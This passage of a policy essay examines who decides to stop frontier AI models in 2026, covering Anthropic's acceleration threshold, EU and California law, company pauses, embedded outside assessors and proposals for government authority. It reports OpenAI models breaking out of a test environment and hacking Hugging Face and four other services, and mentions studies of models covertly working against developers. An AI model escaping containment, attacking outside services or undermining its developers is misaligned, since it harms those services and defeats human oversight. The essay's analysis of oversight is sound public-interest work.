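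The latest amendment, from July 2026, changes how Anthropic judges whether AI has begun to speed up its own development dramatically. One of Anthropic's tests is whether the overall rate of progress has doubled. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one, or 81-fold growth. But suppose progress without AI's help has slowed to threefold a year, and AI brings it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate people would achieve alone, but under the amendment this doesn't cross the threshold. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady overall rate suggests that progress will continue at the same pace.

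That definition affects when external review is required. Anthropic must obtain one when a Risk Report covers a model beyond this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The requirement doesn't apply if the company decides that no model has crossed the threshold. Since April 2026, however, the trust has been able to demand an external review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

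### What the law requires developers to assign

Developers of general-purpose AI can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice published in 2025. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for severe risks. A board or one of its committees oversees how the company manages these risks, and managers are responsible for the risks arising from their work. A separate function, perhaps under a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those managers, and internal or external auditors check that the arrangement works. Signatories must also define in advance which risks they would accept.

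The company still defines what risk is acceptable. But the European Commission's AI Office can demand information and, as a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't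 specify which officer must decide whether to stop, revise or continue a system, and it gives California no power to approve or block a model before release.

Companies can satisfy these laws with documents separate from their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has shown it will write one document for the law and another "for real". There is a reasonable case for separate documents, because companies might publish less ambitious goals if each one became enforceable. But a court might not enforce the promises the public knows best.

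### Who stopped models in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have a Critical level of cyber capability and required its strictest security for work on them. Many tasks had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems.

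This is roughly what the Preparedness Framework required for a Critical model, so the threshold had a real and expensive effect. But OpenAI tightened its controls after its models had already attacked five outside services. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that the company also dissolved its Preparedness team that August, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile begun revising the framework. Changing the criteria after such a serious failure is sensible, but OpenAI was also deciding how outsiders would judge its next model.

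In September, OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

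The decision is good evidence that a company can stop a valuable product without an order from a regulator, but weaker evidence that the company's procedure works. To judge the procedure, an outsider would need to know what test result OpenAI required, whether it set that requirement before seeing the result, and who made the decision. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. It says its advisory group and board committee "may" review or oversee these decisions, which leaves unclear when they must.

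In November, Anthropic also paused the general release of its own new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described the training delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop its successors. These measures slow Anthropic's work and cost it money, but it could shorten or abandon them if a competitor pulled ahead.

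In June, by contrast, the US government overrode a company. According to an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. For those 19 days, the department was the final decision-maker, although none of the company's frameworks gives it that role. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries and buyers, so they contain no general standard for how safe a model must be. The episode shows that a government can stop a deployed model quickly, but not that it had a good threshold for doing so.

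### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a list of amendments, including those that weaken a requirement. It also discloses when it removes something from the public version of a Risk Report, and gives the full version to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

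Outsiders have only recently begun to see more of the evidence behind such decisions. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will work as "embedded assessors" with access to some internal resources. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

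Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the actual arrangements are more limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

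The rules on publication are better designed. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

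| What the company promises | What outsiders can confirm | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish regular Risk Reports | Whether a report appears, and that it has gaps | Whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion |
| Anthropic will obtain an external review in certain cases | Whether a review appears, and what it concludes | Whether Anthropic was right that no review was due |
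| OpenAI will review safety before each stage | That it has held back at least one model | Whether other models passed by a comfortable margin |
| OpenAI will give assessors deep access | The assessors' published findings and complaints | Whether anything important lies outside their access |
| Either company will stop if the risk is too high | Pauses that the company announces | Occasions when it should have stopped but did not |

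The last row is the hardest to check because a company has good reason to publicise a cautious decision and little reason to mention a threshold it nearly enforced. Lawsuits may eventually reveal more, since they can force a company to produce internal documents, though usually long after the decision. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

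### The case for company discretion

The people who train a model usually know more about it than any outsider, and they can stop a training run immediately. They can also change a test as soon as they find it measures the wrong thing. Anthropic abandoned fixed tests partly because they might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. A regulator that wrote a particular test into law might still be enforcing it years after unsafe models had learned to pass it.

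A company can also choose to do more than the law requires, as in the 2026 pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that responsible practices spread because job candidates, customers and journalists reward them. Altman promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, but the limits on their access at OpenAI suggest that competitors may announce the same practice without adopting it as fully.

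Outside rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses with many small custom models can't. A $5 million review would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earned $10 billion, but half if it earned $10 million.

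This objection is stronger against rules that apply to everyone than against rules that apply only to the largest developers. In a legislative framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and using revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers. That would spare most of the businesses that concern Sacks, but it could exempt a dangerous model from a small company. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Legislators would have to decide how much of that risk to accept in return for lower costs.

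### The case for outside authority

The people whom a dangerous model could harm have no vote on the company's board, while its executives have strong financial reasons to continue with the model. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its market value fell from $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. Its chief executive still delayed a model under such pressure, but no outsider had agreed that the executives of a listed company should decide how much catastrophic risk the public bears.

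Anthropic largely accepts this argument. It recommends in its policy that third parties should decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe and whether each case is adequate. A shared authority would also remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause, because a law can bind all competitors in a country at once.

Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for such a law, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it found unsafe. Evaluators would work inside companies with access like that of employees. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic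 has adopted on its own. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The proposal moves the power to stop an AI system from the company to the government, but leaves several decisions open. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments, but asks who would do the auditing and who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. A company that wanted to evade the requirement could write a long report that disclosed little. If developers chose and paid their auditors, the auditors would have the same conflict of interest as a trial committee that depends on its sponsor.

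Amodei opposes a general pause. He argues that authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise leaves the judgement with the company. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to make that judgement instead, and have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Their bill would settle who sets the threshold, but someone would still have to judge whether a given model had crossed it.

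Legislation could take a while. In September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but by early December no new federal law had followed. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may improve a bill's chances, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may respond coldly.

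A government can also misuse the power to stop a model, perhaps to punish a company it dislikes or to favour that company's competitors. It may lack the expertise to judge a safety case. These are good reasons to limit the power, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June suggests how. A law could require the agency to publish its threshold in advance, give written reasons for each order, and let the developer appeal to a court while the order stayed in force. The developer could still stop its own model at any time, but would need the agency's consent to resume after an order or to weaken a safeguard the agency had required.
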